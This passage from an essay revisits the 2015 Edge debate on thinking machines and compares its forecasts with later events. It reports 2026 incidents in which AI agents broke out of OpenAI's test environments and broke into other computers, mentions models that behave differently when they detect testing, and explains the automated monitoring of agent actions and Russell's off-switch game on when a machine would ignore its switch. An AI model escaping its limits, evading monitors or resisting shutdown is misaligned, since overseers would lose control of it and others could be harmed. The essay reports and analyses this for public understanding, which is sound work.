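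These events are strong evidence against the word "easy". Dietterich drew a comparison with engineers who test new devices, but an agent with a task and a talent for breaking into computers may look for a way around the limits on its resources, which a prototype doesn't do. On the other hand, the limit that failed was on access to networks and other computers. As far as anyone has reported, no agent in these incidents trained a more capable successor, which is the use of resources that Dietterich most wanted to prevent. Limits on training may be easier to enforce, because a large training run occupies many expensive processors for weeks and people would probably notice.

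Events supported Pinker more than Dietterich in one respect. He predicted that people would get feedback from imperfect systems and act on it, and they did, at considerable cost to a company that wanted to sell the product. But in July the feedback came from the victim, a week after the break-in was over. That is good enough when the damage can be repaired, but it is little evidence about failures where it can't.

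His picture of humans holding the screwdriver at every stage is also out of date. Anthropic automatically checks every action its agents try to take, and in August it blocked more than 20,000 out of over a billion, or about one in 47,000. A second automatic system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and people see about 50 of the most serious. The safeguard on these agents is therefore mostly other software, though there may be no better arrangement, since no staff could read everything that 30,000 agents do.

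The pauses were also narrower than they sound. In the week after OpenAI restricted Astra, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59 per cent, but researchers moved much of it to other models, offsetting about 85 per cent of the drop. OpenAI wrote that computing power under new controls "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses". A pause on one model can therefore leave the company's research continuing at nearly the same rate, so Dietterich's limits would have to apply to its total computing power.

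All of it was voluntary. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hoped the industry would slow down and wanted mandatory safety rules. Anthropic argued that a pause by one laboratory alone only changes who is in the lead. It proposed a verifiable arrangement between laboratories in several countries, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. It has also agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access. This is a modest version of the constant monitoring "by an independent supernational organization" that Poggio, who was not afraid of thinking machines, recommended in 2015. President Trump, by contrast, dismissed the fears as "a hoax" and rejected new rules, Ghaffary reported that September in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its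 research and development*.

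## Which other dangers and questions did respondents put first?

Many of the 2015 respondents worried that people would give machines jobs they couldn't do. This is the opposite of what happened in 2026, when agents that were too capable for the limits around them broke out of OpenAI's tests. Other respondents wrote about who would own the machines, how the law would treat them and whether they could suffer, and some simply looked forward to the machines.

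### Machines trusted beyond their ability

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought the real danger was "basically clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence", as quoted in The Marginalian's *What to Think About Machines That Think*. The danger grows unnoticed because each step towards it is sensible. Nobody does long sums on paper when a calculator is handy, and a satnav keeps track of where you are better than you can. Dennett had no objection to relying on such tools as long as people didn't fool themselves about what the machines understood and kept up their own skills.

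In *We Built Them, But We Don't Understand Them*, the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and the economist Sendhil Mullainathan (2015) explained how the overconfidence arises. They wrote that programmers understand each step they write, but the program takes billions of steps, and nobody can tell from the code how it will eventually behave. Because its behaviour resembles ours, they argued, we assume its reasoning does too.

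Their example is a lender whose algorithm has learned from millions of small consumer loans to judge which are worth granting, and does so better than people could. If the lender then gives it a few thousand loans to complicated businesses, it "quickly starts to flail", because it no longer has the many simple, repetitive cases that made it good. The area where the algorithm works, which they call its comfort zone, is hard to describe, and users can easily go outside it.

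Even inside that zone, people ask questions that nobody can answer. A refused customer wants to know what to change before applying again. An executive asks whether a system that works in Britain will work in Brazil. A data scientist asks what more data to collect. Human intuition is a poor guide to that choice, because the machine doesn't think like us and already outperforms us.

The customer's question turned out to be the easiest. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed counterfactual explanations, which don't require anyone to examine how the algorithm works. The lender reruns the refused application with small changes until the algorithm approves it, then tells the customer, for example, that £2,000 more income would have been enough. This explains the algorithm's decision, but the algorithm may not be a good guide to creditworthiness. If it has learned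 that owners of a certain phone repay more often, the easiest way to get approved may be to borrow a friend's phone. The executive can also get a partial answer by testing the system on past Brazilian loans, but only on those that were granted, since nobody knows whether the refused applicants would have repaid.

The musician Brian Eno was untroubled by the lack of understanding. His morning porridge depends on a worldwide system of oil fields, factories and trades, and nobody understands more than a small part of it. That's a fair reply to anyone who demands complete understanding before using anything. But somebody understands the stove and somebody else understands the oil rig, so there is a person to call when either fails, while there may be no such person for a trained neural network.

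### What researchers can now see inside a model

Kleinberg and Mullainathan noticed an early interest in algorithms that their creators could understand. That interest has grown into a research field called interpretability, which includes Anthropic's March 2025 study of how a model adds 36 and 59. To trace the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers built a stand-in for the model out of parts that are easier to label and mapped which parts influenced which. When they asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model first represented Texas and then produced Austin. When they replaced the internal signal for Texas with the one for California, it answered Sacramento. The researchers' account of these steps is a real explanation because it predicted what a change would do.

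The researchers also found that the model declines questions about people by default, and that recognising a familiar name, such as Michael Jordan's, turns this default off. When they forced the signal for "familiar" on for an invented man called Michael Batkin, the model answered that he played chess. They suspect that some ordinary fabrications happen in the same way, when a model recognises a name but has no other information about the person. So the model has a rough but fallible way of detecting the limits of its knowledge.

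Anthropic reported that the method gave satisfying results on only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and even then captured only a fraction of the computation. Understanding how the model handled a prompt of a few dozen words took a person several hours. That same month, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting a network's activity into nameable features, had done worse than a much simpler technique at detecting harmful requests. The team moved away from using the autoencoders. In 2026, the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in still had to infer the agents' reasons mainly from what the agents had written.

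Kleinberg and Mullainathan had suggested that people who couldn't follow a system's steps might learn when to trust it, as they learn when to trust another intelligent being. People still mostly judge whole systems this way, but it works less well on a system that behaves differently when it detects signs of testing.

### Who gets to see whom?

In *He Who Pays The AI, Calls The Tune*, Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, argued that the coming shock would be from machines that help some people see others more clearly. For millions of years, he wrote, people tried to deceive each other, and to detect deception, with the same eyes and brains. Now everyone leaves a trail of data that software can analyse. He compared this to a predator with colour vision arriving in a forest where all the other animals see in black and white, so that "half of your camouflage doesn't work, and you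 don't know which half".

He cited the work of the psychologist Michal Kosinski for the claim that four Facebook "likes" are enough, on average, to tell whether someone is gay or straight. The result that Kosinski and two colleagues published in 2013 is less dramatic. They used all of a volunteer's likes, typically dozens, and given one gay man and one straight man, their model could tell which was which 88 per cent of the time. Picking out the gay men in a crowd is much harder. Suppose that 50 men in a group of 1,000 are gay, and that a model of roughly that quality correctly classifies 80 per cent of the gay men and 80 per cent of the straight men. It flags 40 gay men and 190 straight men, so only about one flagged man in six is gay. A government that used such a model to persecute gay men would identify most of them, but it would also target a much larger number of straight men.

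Language models have made such guesses cheaper. In 2023, Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich gave GPT-4 comments by Reddit users and asked it to infer facts such as where the users lived and what they earned. Its first guess was right in about 85 per cent of cases.

Anderson then asked whether only the authorities would have this enhanced sight. If a policeman's glasses could show him your arrest record, could yours show you the complaints against him? Access to such tools has been uneven so far. Since 2025, American immigration officers have used a phone app that matches a stranger's face against government databases. Two Harvard students had already shown in 2024 that anyone could do something similar with Meta's camera glasses and a commercial face-search site. But in October 2025, Apple removed an app that people used to report sightings of immigration officers, at the Justice Department's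 request.

Alex Pentland of MIT made a more general argument about power. In *The Global Artificial Intelligence Is Here*, Pentland (2015) described phones, credit cards and satellites as the eyes and ears of an AI that already exists, with a central brain about as coordinated as a worm's. He traced this AI back thousands of years, treating laws as a kind of algorithm that bureaucrats execute. He worried that a few people could control it and steer the thoughts of very large groups without those groups noticing. His examples were China's internet censorship, America's National Security Agency and both major American political parties.

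Pentland also wanted to replace most of today's international bureaucrats with digital systems that would distribute resources "according to plan". He hoped a large and diverse group of people would guide the systems, but didn't say who would draw up the plan or how anyone could overrule it. He also mentioned briefly that an AI "independent of human participation" could lead to nightmares, so he worried about loss of control as well as concentrated power.

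Kai Krause put a "quite human" danger first, since AI systems were already going to insurers, drug companies, energy multinationals and the military. He told Edge that the idea of one large machine overtaking anything was "laughable". He didn't say what these customers would do with the systems. His list is persuasive about who will have AI, but it doesn't show that the AI will always do what those customers want.

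Some harm can occur without bad intentions. The neuroscientist Kate Jeffery considered what it would take to build a machine without human prejudice. To be useful among people, it must predict how they will behave, so it will build templates for young and old, men and women, black and white. These templates are stereotypes, and she observed that they would give the machine an advantage because stereotypes "do, somewhat, reflect reality". Prejudice would therefore return as a side effect of accuracy. Deleting race from Kleinberg and Mullainathan's loan records wouldn't prevent this if an applicant's address or shopping still revealed it.

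### Punishing a machine

Two Swiss artists gave a program $100 in bitcoin a week to buy random items on an anonymous black market, and it bought ten ecstasy tablets and a fake Hungarian passport. Schneier (2015), in *When Thinking Machines Break The Law*, used the case to ask what happens as the link between such machines and their owners weakens. The law works mostly by catching some criminals afterwards and punishing them to deter others, rather than by stopping crimes in advance. A machine has no shame, fining it seems meaningless, and prison would be no hardship. Schneier compared machines to suicide terrorists, for whom the prospect of punishment is irrelevant.

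Swiss prosecutors had little trouble with the shopper because they could look to the people responsible for it. They seized the exhibits, decided that the artists had acted reasonably for the sake of public debate, and returned everything except the drugs. Courts have long held people responsible when whatever directly caused the harm can't be deterred. A lawsuit can't deter a tiger, for example, so the law makes its keeper pay for the harm it does, which gives the keeper a reason to buy a strong cage.

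Air Canada has already tried to avoid that role. After its chatbot misinformed a bereaved passenger about refunds, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and made the airline pay.

Schneier's argument is stronger where there is no keeper to sue, or where many people each contributed a little. In his example of a military drone, one programmer might have written the detection software and another the code that decides when to fire, an officer might have typed in the mission, and the drone might have rewritten its own software since. Strict liability could still make the army that deployed it pay, if somebody can take that army to court. If the drone deserted, as he imagined, a later fine would not help the people it went on to attack.

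In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that, to keep humans safe, advanced AIs should be able to own property and make contracts. This would have surprised most of the Edge respondents. A machine with something to lose would have a reason to keep its agreements, and fines would matter to it. But the same rights would give a machine with bad goals a legal way to gather resources, the behaviour that Omohundro and Bostrom feared.

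### Could a machine suffer, and would it have rights?

Brockman had asked whether AIs would expect civil rights. One respondent argued that machines would struggle to win them because humanity is a "positional good", the economist Fred Hirsch's term for something valuable mainly because it is scarce. People who already count as human therefore have an incentive to exclude machines, as they have excluded other people in the past. The US states of Idaho and Utah have since passed laws, in 2022 and 2024 respectively, that rule out legal personhood for AI.

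Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher of mind, started from suffering. Metzinger (2015), in *What If They Need To Suffer?*, set out four conditions, all of which a system must meet before it can suffer:

1. It is conscious. People in dreamless sleep or under anaesthesia do not suffer.
2. It has a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences the pain as its own.
3. Some of its states feel bad to it, because its preferences have been frustrated or are going to be.
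4. It can't step back from these states. They seem simply real, as a toothache does even to a philosopher who doubts the existence of teeth. Metzinger calls this transparency.

By his definition, a system that fails any one of these four conditions can't suffer. He didn't know whether meeting all four was enough, but he thought people would then have to err on the side of caution and include the system in their moral concern. He was "strictly against even risking this".

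The conditions are more useful for designing a system than for checking one. An engineer who wants to be safe needs to leave out only one of the four, but someone examining a finished system has to begin with consciousness, for which there is no agreed test. Metzinger's essay doesn't include a test either.

Murray Shanahan, a specialist in cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, raised the same issue in *Consciousness In Human-Level Artificial Intelligence* (2015). In the passage that MIRI printed, he suggests that one aspect of suffering comes from thwarted goals. An animal's behaviour makes sense in light of its needs, which can go unmet. A human-level AI would surely have a complicated set of goals, and somebody could frustrate every one of them. Shanahan suspects that we couldn't say whether it would suffer until we met such a machine. On Metzinger's account, thwarted goals are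 not enough for suffering, or a chess program in a hopeless position would suffer. The program would also have to experience the defeat as its own.

In a later talk on Edge, *The Space of Possible Minds*, Shanahan argued that aspects of consciousness found together in humans may occur separately in machines, so an AI might be aware of its surroundings but unable to suffer. More recently, he told the interviewer Johnathan Bi that people who worry about turning off a conscious machine should perhaps think carefully before turning it on.

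At least one AI company now has policies on this. In 2024 Anthropic hired a researcher, Kyle Fish, to work on the welfare of its models, and he later estimated a chance of about 15 per cent that current models are conscious. In August 2025 the company let two Claude models end conversations with persistently abusive users. That November it promised to keep the weights (the numbers that define a model) of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, and to interview each model before retiring it. Anthropic's guiding document for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the model's moral status as deeply uncertain.

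These measures require little effort, which is a reason to adopt them even at low odds. Metzinger recommended that nobody build a system that might suffer, whereas Anthropic builds such systems and gives them an exit. If the 15 per cent estimate were right, he would probably think an exit button inadequate.

Mustafa Suleyman, one of the three DeepMind founders who answered Edge in 2015 and now head of Microsoft's AI division, called the study of model welfare premature and dangerous in August 2025, because it would encourage people to believe that chatbots are conscious and to campaign for their rights. He wants companies to avoid building AI that seems conscious. That would protect users from a false belief, but if the AI were conscious after all, it would also remove the signs that could help people notice.

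Asking models whether they have feelings doesn't settle the question, since they learned to talk about feelings from people who have them. In October 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether models can report anything about their own states. He inserted the internal pattern for a concept, such as a loud noise, into a model's processing and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. The best models identified the concept about 20 per cent of the time. This is some evidence that a model's reports are linked to its internal state, but it is a poor basis for trusting those reports and doesn't show whether the state feels like anything.

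### Playing like a computer

In *Thinking about People Who Think like Machines*, the physicist Haim Harari (2015) argued that the gap between people and machines can close from either side, and that people were wrongly closing it by becoming more like machines, following rules even when they defied common sense. In one of his examples, schoolbooks converted to metric units changed a view of "approximately 100 miles" to one of "approximately 160.934 km". Another was a rule that forbids adding an accessible bathroom to an old building because a lift can't be added too.

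Bureaucrats did this long before computers, and some of Harari's examples, such as his complaint that people insist mainly on the rights of criminals, are political opinions that he presents as common sense. His conversion example is also dated. A current chatbot would almost certainly write "about 160 km", so the literal-mindedness he attributed to machines was a trait of the software of his time.

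There is better evidence for a narrower version of his worry. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development examined hundreds of thousands of recorded talks and podcasts, and found that after ChatGPT's release speakers began to use more of the words typical of it, such as "delve". Garry Kasparov had noticed the same kind of drift in chess, writing in his 2010 *New York Review of Books* essay "The Chess Master and the Computer" that "humans today are starting to play more like computers".

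Terrence Sejnowski made the opposite case, predicting that people would become "smarter and more capable", and he used chess to support it. After IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, people kept playing, trained with programs and got better. Talented children from small places could now compete with players from the great chess centres. His example was the world champion, Magnus Carlsen, who came from a small town in Norway. Sejnowski gave Carlsen's rating as 2882, the highest in history, and that of Komodo 8, a program anyone could buy, as 3303. Under the standard formula, a player 421 points behind should score about 8 per cent, though the two ratings come from different pools of opponents. Sejnowski hoped software would one day act as a personal mentor to each student.

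A 2023 study by Fabian Gaessler and Henning Piezunka supports Sejnowski's claim about chess in small communities. They examined how chess computers spread before 1997 and found that the machines helped players who had few human training partners.

Besides training with a machine, a player can team up with one during a game. Kasparov proposed this as a way to combine "the best of man and machine", and in 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won a tournament that was open to such teams and included grandmasters. These teams now have little advantage over a program alone. The best programs have ratings above 3,600, and in correspondence chess, where the rules allow players to consult them, leading players now draw nearly every game. A person can still help by choosing which lines to examine, but can rarely improve on the program's move.

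### Teams at work

The same question arises in offices and hospitals. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone of MIT combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the teams did better than people alone but worse than the better partner alone. Adding AI helped when people were the stronger partner, but adding a person made the result worse when the AI was stronger, probably because people overruled it at the wrong times. Teams did better at creating things than at making decisions.

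Work published in 2025 is more encouraging about output. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble a product-development task, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents and found that they resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour after their firm introduced an AI assistant. The least skilled agents gained most. The best agents gained almost nothing, although the software had learned from their conversations. The firm spread the best agents' skill to the others without paying the best agents for it, much as Lanier described happening to translators on a larger scale.

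Whether people become *smarter* depends on what happens when the machine is gone, and several studies have tested that directly.

| Study | People | With AI | Afterwards, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues (2025) | Nearly 1,000 Turkish secondary-school pupils | Practice marks in maths up 48% | Exam marks 17% lower than those of pupils who never had it |
| Budzyń and colleagues (2025) | Doctors at four Polish colonoscopy centres | Not the subject of the comparison | Share of patients in whom they found precancerous growths fell from 28% to 22% |
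| Shen and Tamkin (2026) | 52 programmers learning a new tool | No significant gain in speed | Quiz score 50%, against 67% for those who coded by hand |

The Polish doctors' figures compare the months before and after AI was introduced, so something else may have changed. The other two studies were randomised. In the school experiment, another group used a version of the chatbot that gave hints instead of answers. Those pupils did even better during practice and showed no significant loss in the exam. That version is closer to what Sejnowski meant by a mentor. His prediction seems to hold when people use the machine to practise, while Dennett's fear that skills would waste away seems to hold when they use it just to get work done.

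Tim O'Reilly described the partnership still more warmly. In the passage that MIRI printed, he compares people to the microbes in our bodies, without which we would die. A global AI might similarly live in symbiosis with the human minds inside it, with their collective output serving as its thoughts. The image is attractive, and accurate for systems that learn from what people write, but it is less reassuring for any one person. Chess programs once learned from human games, but the strongest now learn largely by playing themselves, as AlphaZero did, so human players contribute very little.

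### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

Nicholas Carr, who writes about the effects of technology, thought the argument over superintelligence pointed people in the wrong direction. He ends his Edge essay, *A Crisis of Control*, by insisting that the risks of AI "are here now". His main example is the near-bankruptcy of the trading firm Knight Capital, which Muehlhauser had also cited. On 1 August 2012 the firm switched on a new program that flooded the stock exchanges with irrational orders. The program made more than four million trades, worth $7 billion, in the 45 minutes its programmers needed to stop it.

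Carr wrote that in the nineteenth century factories and railways outgrew people's ability to keep track of them, which led to train crashes and gluts of goods. Data processing, beginning with punch cards, restored control. He argued that by 2015 people could no longer keep track of the data processing they were supposed to supervise.

The Knight accident is a good example of Carr's crisis, though a poor example of AI, because the system had not learned anything. American regulators found that a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, where an order then activated an old, defective function. The regulators fined the company $12 million, so it did face Schneier's deterrent. The accident was so bad because the program was fast and there was no reliable way to stop it, and people worry about the same features in far more capable systems. A firm that fixed these problems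 because of Knight would be safer from both similar accidents and the dangers of more capable systems.

Others shared Carr's complaint, including Lanier, who had called the focus on algorithms a massive misdirection. The complaint became much more common in 2023, when hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement on the risk of extinction, and critics replied that such talk drew attention away from discrimination, surveillance and lost jobs. The complaint can mean that the public stops caring about those harms or that institutions stop working on them, and each claim needs its own evidence.

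Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested the first in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in PNAS in 2025. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society such as bias, or emphasised its benefits. They then answered questions about a range of risks.

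People who read about catastrophe became more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms. Across the experiments, participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones.

This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that worrying about extinction leaves less for other dangers. It is weaker evidence about what years of coverage might do, because the participants answered soon after reading a few headlines. People can also say on a questionnaire that they are very worried about everything, while newspapers have limited front-page space and regulators have limited budgets.

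The evidence about institutions comes mostly from individual cases, which support different conclusions. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans social scoring, restricts the use of AI in hiring, and requires the makers of the most powerful models to assess systemic risks, so it addresses both concerns. In February 2025, though, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, so that it could concentrate on threats such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. The institute had limited staff, and one concern displaced the other. It is hard to blame this on talk of extinction, since the government was turning towards national security and economic growth at the time, but the case does show that institutions sometimes have to choose.

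The complaint is even weaker when applied to methods, because the two concerns may share some of them. Interpretability might explain a refused loan as well as a break-in, and a duty to test systems before release would catch some failures of both kinds. The two concerns compete for the same scarce researchers, but less than they would if each needed its own tools.

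## Did the debate change minds, and what do its participants say now?

Most of the press treated the 2015 answers as a display of famous people disagreeing. Edge kept a log of the coverage from January 2015 to June 2018, and the items are friendly, as one would expect of a publisher's own collection. El Mundo in Madrid covered the answers on 18 January. Another Spanish article, in February, presented Dennett and John Mather as the two extremes. Dennett scorned the "urban legend" that robots will dominate us, while Mather, a Nobel-winning astrophysicist at NASA, was convinced that AI would arrive quite soon because so much money was going into it.

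Other writers used the parts of the debates that suited them. One columnist read the replies to Lanier and thought only Lanier and Brooks were worth reading. In May, two business researchers searched the January answers for evidence that computers would make workers more effective instead of replacing them.

The book came out in October 2015 as *What to Think About Machines That Think*. It has 541 pages of essays, by MIRI's count, and many of them have new titles. Dietterich's "How To Create an Intelligence Explosion" became "How to Prevent an Intelligence Explosion", which is closer to what he wanted. Gelernter's contribution argues that computers will never think, although an advance review in July said every contributor knew a thinking computer was possible "and, therefore, inevitable". The review's inference is also wrong, because many possible things never happen. In December 2015 a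 Boston bookseller listed the collection among the paperbacks she was selling lots of. A German edition followed in 2017, and a Polish publication printed extracts in 2018.

People who already held a view used the essays to support it. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* (2017), Michael Shermer, one of the 18 commentators and a Scientific American columnist, based his case against doomsday scenarios on Pinker's remarks about alpha-male psychology. MIRI used the essays in its digest to support the other side.

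### A funder reads "The Myth of AI"

Open Philanthropy, which now operates as Coefficient Giving, had not yet decided whether to spend money on AI risk and was looking for the best case against doing so. Its 2015 report, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, included a short reading list for newcomers, with the replies to Lanier straight after Bostrom's book. MIRI's digest repeated the report's remark that those replies were "broadly representative" of the case against worrying, but left out its verdict that they were "largely unconvincing". Open Philanthropy shared Russell's complaint that many of the critics ignored the better arguments.

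The report describes the Edge discussion as a response to *Superintelligence*, which is a little unfair to Lanier. His complaints about translators and recommendation engines look evasive only if you expect a reply to Bostrom. The description fits Pinker and several other commentators better.

Edge probably didn't persuade Open Philanthropy, whose staff already thought the subject worth investigating. They had been talking to people at MIRI since 2011, and in early 2014 they interviewed both Russell and Dietterich, months before Lanier's conversation with Brockman. They had also asked senior computer scientists for a sophisticated argument that the risk wasn't worth preparing for, but found none there or among the sceptics on Edge. The report also recommends Muehlhauser's collected replies to objections, and discloses that he had by then left MIRI for a job at GiveWell, the charity evaluator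 from which Open Philanthropy grew.

Open Philanthropy, the funder, also had doubts, and they are better than most of those on Edge. Losing control of a machine seems to require a very broad agent that plans its own actions across many fields, and people might build powerful tools that only analyse and advise long before they build such an agent. Progress through the human range might also be slow. Chess programs took decades to get from the level of the top few tens of thousands of players to beating everyone. Open Philanthropy thought campaigning for regulation would be premature and guessed the largest risks were probably at least a couple of decades away. It still wanted to prepare, because the uncertainty was extreme and the stakes were enormous.

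The organisation named AI risk a priority in March 2015, and GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) records a payment of $1,186,000 that August for more safety research. The next year a follow-up with the same main title, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, announced that AI would be "a major priority" for the organisation and a larger bet than any of its other causes. One of the two scientific advisers behind the 2015 report was Dario Amodei, then a researcher at Baidu and now the head of Anthropic.

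### Puerto Rico, January 2015

The August grant went to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit led by Max Tegmark. The institute had recently done more than any essay to make the subject respectable among computer scientists. From 2 to 5 January 2015 it brought about 80 people to a hotel in Puerto Rico to discuss AI's future. In the second week of January it published an open letter calling for research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial", with a long list of suggested topics. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio signed it, although none of them wrote for Edge. On 15 January Musk gave the institute $10 million for research grants, and about 300 applicants requested nearly $100 million in total.

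Many of the guests in Puerto Rico were also answering Brockman's question at about the same time. Russell, Bostrom, Tallinn, Dietterich, Yudkowsky, Sam Harris and all three DeepMind founders attended. So did Poggio, who told Edge that he was not afraid of machines that think. Norvig signed the letter in the same month that he called AI just another tool in his essay.

There is no evidence that Lanier's talk led to the institute's meeting. Open Philanthropy's report cites both without connecting them. The institute had started in the spring of 2014, and a meeting of that size takes months to arrange, so the planning almost certainly began before Lanier gave his talk. It is more likely that both were responses to Bostrom's book, Hawking's article and DeepMind's results, which had reached everyone involved within a few months.

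It is also hard to tell how much the letter shows about its signatories' views. Open Philanthropy was unsure whether they had meant to endorse work on loss of control. It reasoned that if they had, the problem should be taken more seriously, and that if they had signed without thinking about it, this was also concerning, because people well placed to examine the issue were failing to do so. On this reasoning, neither reading of the signatures could have lowered anyone's estimate of the danger, so they can't have been much of a test of it.

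### What Russell did next

Russell turned his reply to Lanier into a research programme. In 2016 he founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, with $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy, to work on machines that don't take their objective as given. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) sets out the idea that the machine should know that it doesn't know the objective, and treat what people do as evidence about it.

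The best illustration is the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell analysed in 2016. A robot is considering an action but isn't sure whether its owner would like the result. It can act, or it can announce its plan and wait, which lets the owner switch it off. Suppose that a good result is worth 10 to the owner, a bad one is worth −10, and switching the robot off is worth 0.

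If the robot thinks the chance of a good result is 60 per cent, going ahead is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If it waits, a sensible owner allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot's uncertainty therefore gives it a reason to leave the switch alone, even though nobody programmed it to like being switched off.

Owners make mistakes, though, and the next table allows for this. Its last column shows how often the owner can choose wrongly before the robot does better by ignoring the switch.

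| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of going ahead | Value of waiting, if the owner never errs | Owner's error rate at which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.0 | 6.0 | 40% |
| 90% | 8.0 | 9.0 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

The last column is the robot's own estimate of its chance of being wrong. A robot that is 99 per cent sure will defer only to an owner who errs less than once in a hundred decisions, and no human owner is that reliable about anything complicated. This is a precise version of Muehlhauser's footnote, which said that the one machine that would let people alter it was one that trusted their judgement over its own. Yudkowsky has argued further that a machine that has learned all it expects to learn about people's wishes gains nothing by asking, and will then act on its conclusions even if they are wrong. Russell's scheme makes deference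 rational only while the machine is uncertain, so it depends on someone making sure that the machine doesn't become confident too early.

Russell's central argument has hardly changed since 2014, but his views on regulation have. In his reply to Lanier, he said that regulating basic research was neither feasible nor sensible. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, and that July he asked a US Senate committee for a regulator with the power to remove unsafe systems from the market. In October 2025 he signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. He could fairly say that training a giant commercial model isn't basic research, but it would still have been surprising to see him sign such calls in 2014.

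His forecasts about the technology have held up less well than his warnings. In the 2022 essay he described language models as brittle and "often parrot-like", and thought the field would probably swing back in the coming decade from pure deep learning towards systems built on logic and probability. So far the opposite has happened. He also agreed with the sceptics that a single scale of intelligence doesn't apply to machines and that there will be no one moment at which AI overtakes people, a point some of them consider decisive. He thinks the danger remains, because a machine only needs great ability at the things that matter for getting its way.

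### The same circle in 2019

Brockman asked his circle a version of the question again in *Possible Minds: Twenty-Five Ways of Looking at AI*, a book of 25 essays that Penguin published in February 2019. Its starting point was Norbert Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings*, which warned in 1950 that a machine that learns need not make the decisions we would have made. At least 15 of the 25 contributors had answered the 2015 question, so the book shows what they thought four years later.

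Few participants had changed their minds. Russell and Tallinn repeated their warnings. Dennett wanted people to build intelligent tools rather than artificial colleagues. In the chapter where he called the paperclip scenarios self-refuting, Pinker also claimed that existing systems worked only on tasks that needed no abstract or stepwise reasoning, and that "none of these programs has made a move toward taking over the lab".

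The format of the debate had changed more than its participants' opinions. In 2015 contributors wrote their answers without seeing one another's. At *Possible Minds*, an evening at the SFJAZZ Center in San Francisco on 25 February, Brockman (2019) interviewed Brooks, Gopnik and Russell on one stage, and Kevin Kelly led the discussion afterwards. Brockman also gathered 15 speakers for two and a half days in Morris, Connecticut, and Edge published their talks, a manuscript of 77,500 words, as *The Possible Minds Conference*.

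One talk there suggests that Russell's problem had become a normal research topic outside the small institutes. Tom Griffiths, a psychologist at Princeton, asked how a superintelligent system would work out what its "cute little pets", the humans, were trying to achieve. It would have to allow for our limits. People can't calculate the zeros of the Riemann zeta function or discover a cure for cancer, he said, but this doesn't mean they aren't interested in those things. A machine that inferred our goals only from what we achieve would wrongly conclude that we don't care much about curing cancer.

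In a written remark, Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who won the Nobel prize in economics, recalled that his teacher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had said in the 1950s that computers would "never" understand language, and then explained that by "never" he meant at least 50 years. Kahneman was puzzled that people kept saying what AI "is" and what it "cannot do" when the new methods were less than ten years old, so that statements in the present tense were "dated almost before they are uttered". He wrote that such a statement is trivial if it concerns the present, and that nobody has defended it as a claim about the next 30 years.

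Within six years of Pinker's sentence about stepwise reasoning in his chapter, companies were selling models that work through a problem in written steps. His sentence about the lab was true when he wrote it, but OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments in 2026. Russell's term "parrot-like" also went out of date, within about a year.

But Kahneman's point doesn't apply to everyone. Faster progress wouldn't refute Gelernter's claim that no computation can be happy or Brooks's warning about performance and competence, because both concern principles. Kahneman's point doesn't support confident optimism either, because showing that "AI can't do X" is indefensible doesn't show that AI will do X by a given date.

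### Who signed in 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Of ten prominent people from the two Edge exchanges, seven signed it: Russell, Harris, Hassabis, Legg, Suleyman, Dennett and Norvig. Marcus, Gopnik and Pinker did not.

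Some of the seven out of ten had not changed their minds. Harris argued in 2015 that superhuman machines would come if people kept making better computers, because the brain is made of ordinary matter and already has general intelligence. He has said much the same ever since.

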